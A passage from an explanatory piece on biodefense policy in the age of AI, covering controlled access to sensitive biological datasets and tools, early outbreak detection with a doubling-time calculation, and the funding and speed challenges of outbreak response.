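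RAND also wants to protect the biological datasets and specialised tools that could be most useful to an attacker. Many of these are public. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5 per cent of the potentially dangerous AI tools for biology were fully open-source. Restricting such datasets and tools could slow medical research, so Guerra proposes levels of access that let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. Researchers outside well-known institutions might find it harder to qualify.

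### Detecting outbreaks and responding

Public health measures work against an outbreak from any source, including a natural one, so the money is useful even if nobody ever attempts an attack. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can look for genetic traces of disease in waste water. Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If the number doubles every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means:

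- 20 days ÷ 5 days = 4 doublings
- 2⁴ = 16 times fewer people infected when the response begins

This assumes that officials act at once. A warning system that nobody trusts or that often raises false alarms would lose much of the benefit.

The measures have broad support. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called for American investment in AI-assisted disease surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and treatments, and in methods of tracing an attack to its source, in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*. OpenAI accepts in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* that resilience depends on public health bodies, laboratories, manufacturing and international cooperation as well as technology. The RAND study also treats preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attacker has less to gain if an outbreak would be contained quickly, although this will not discourage someone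 who wants to cause harm on any scale.

Support for outbreak response is easier to find than lasting funds, because governments have to pay for staff, stockpiles and spare factory capacity even in years without an outbreak. Response is also the slowest part of the system. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years even when it goes well. Until a vaccine is ready, a country must rely on tests, protective equipment and treatments it already has or can make quickly.
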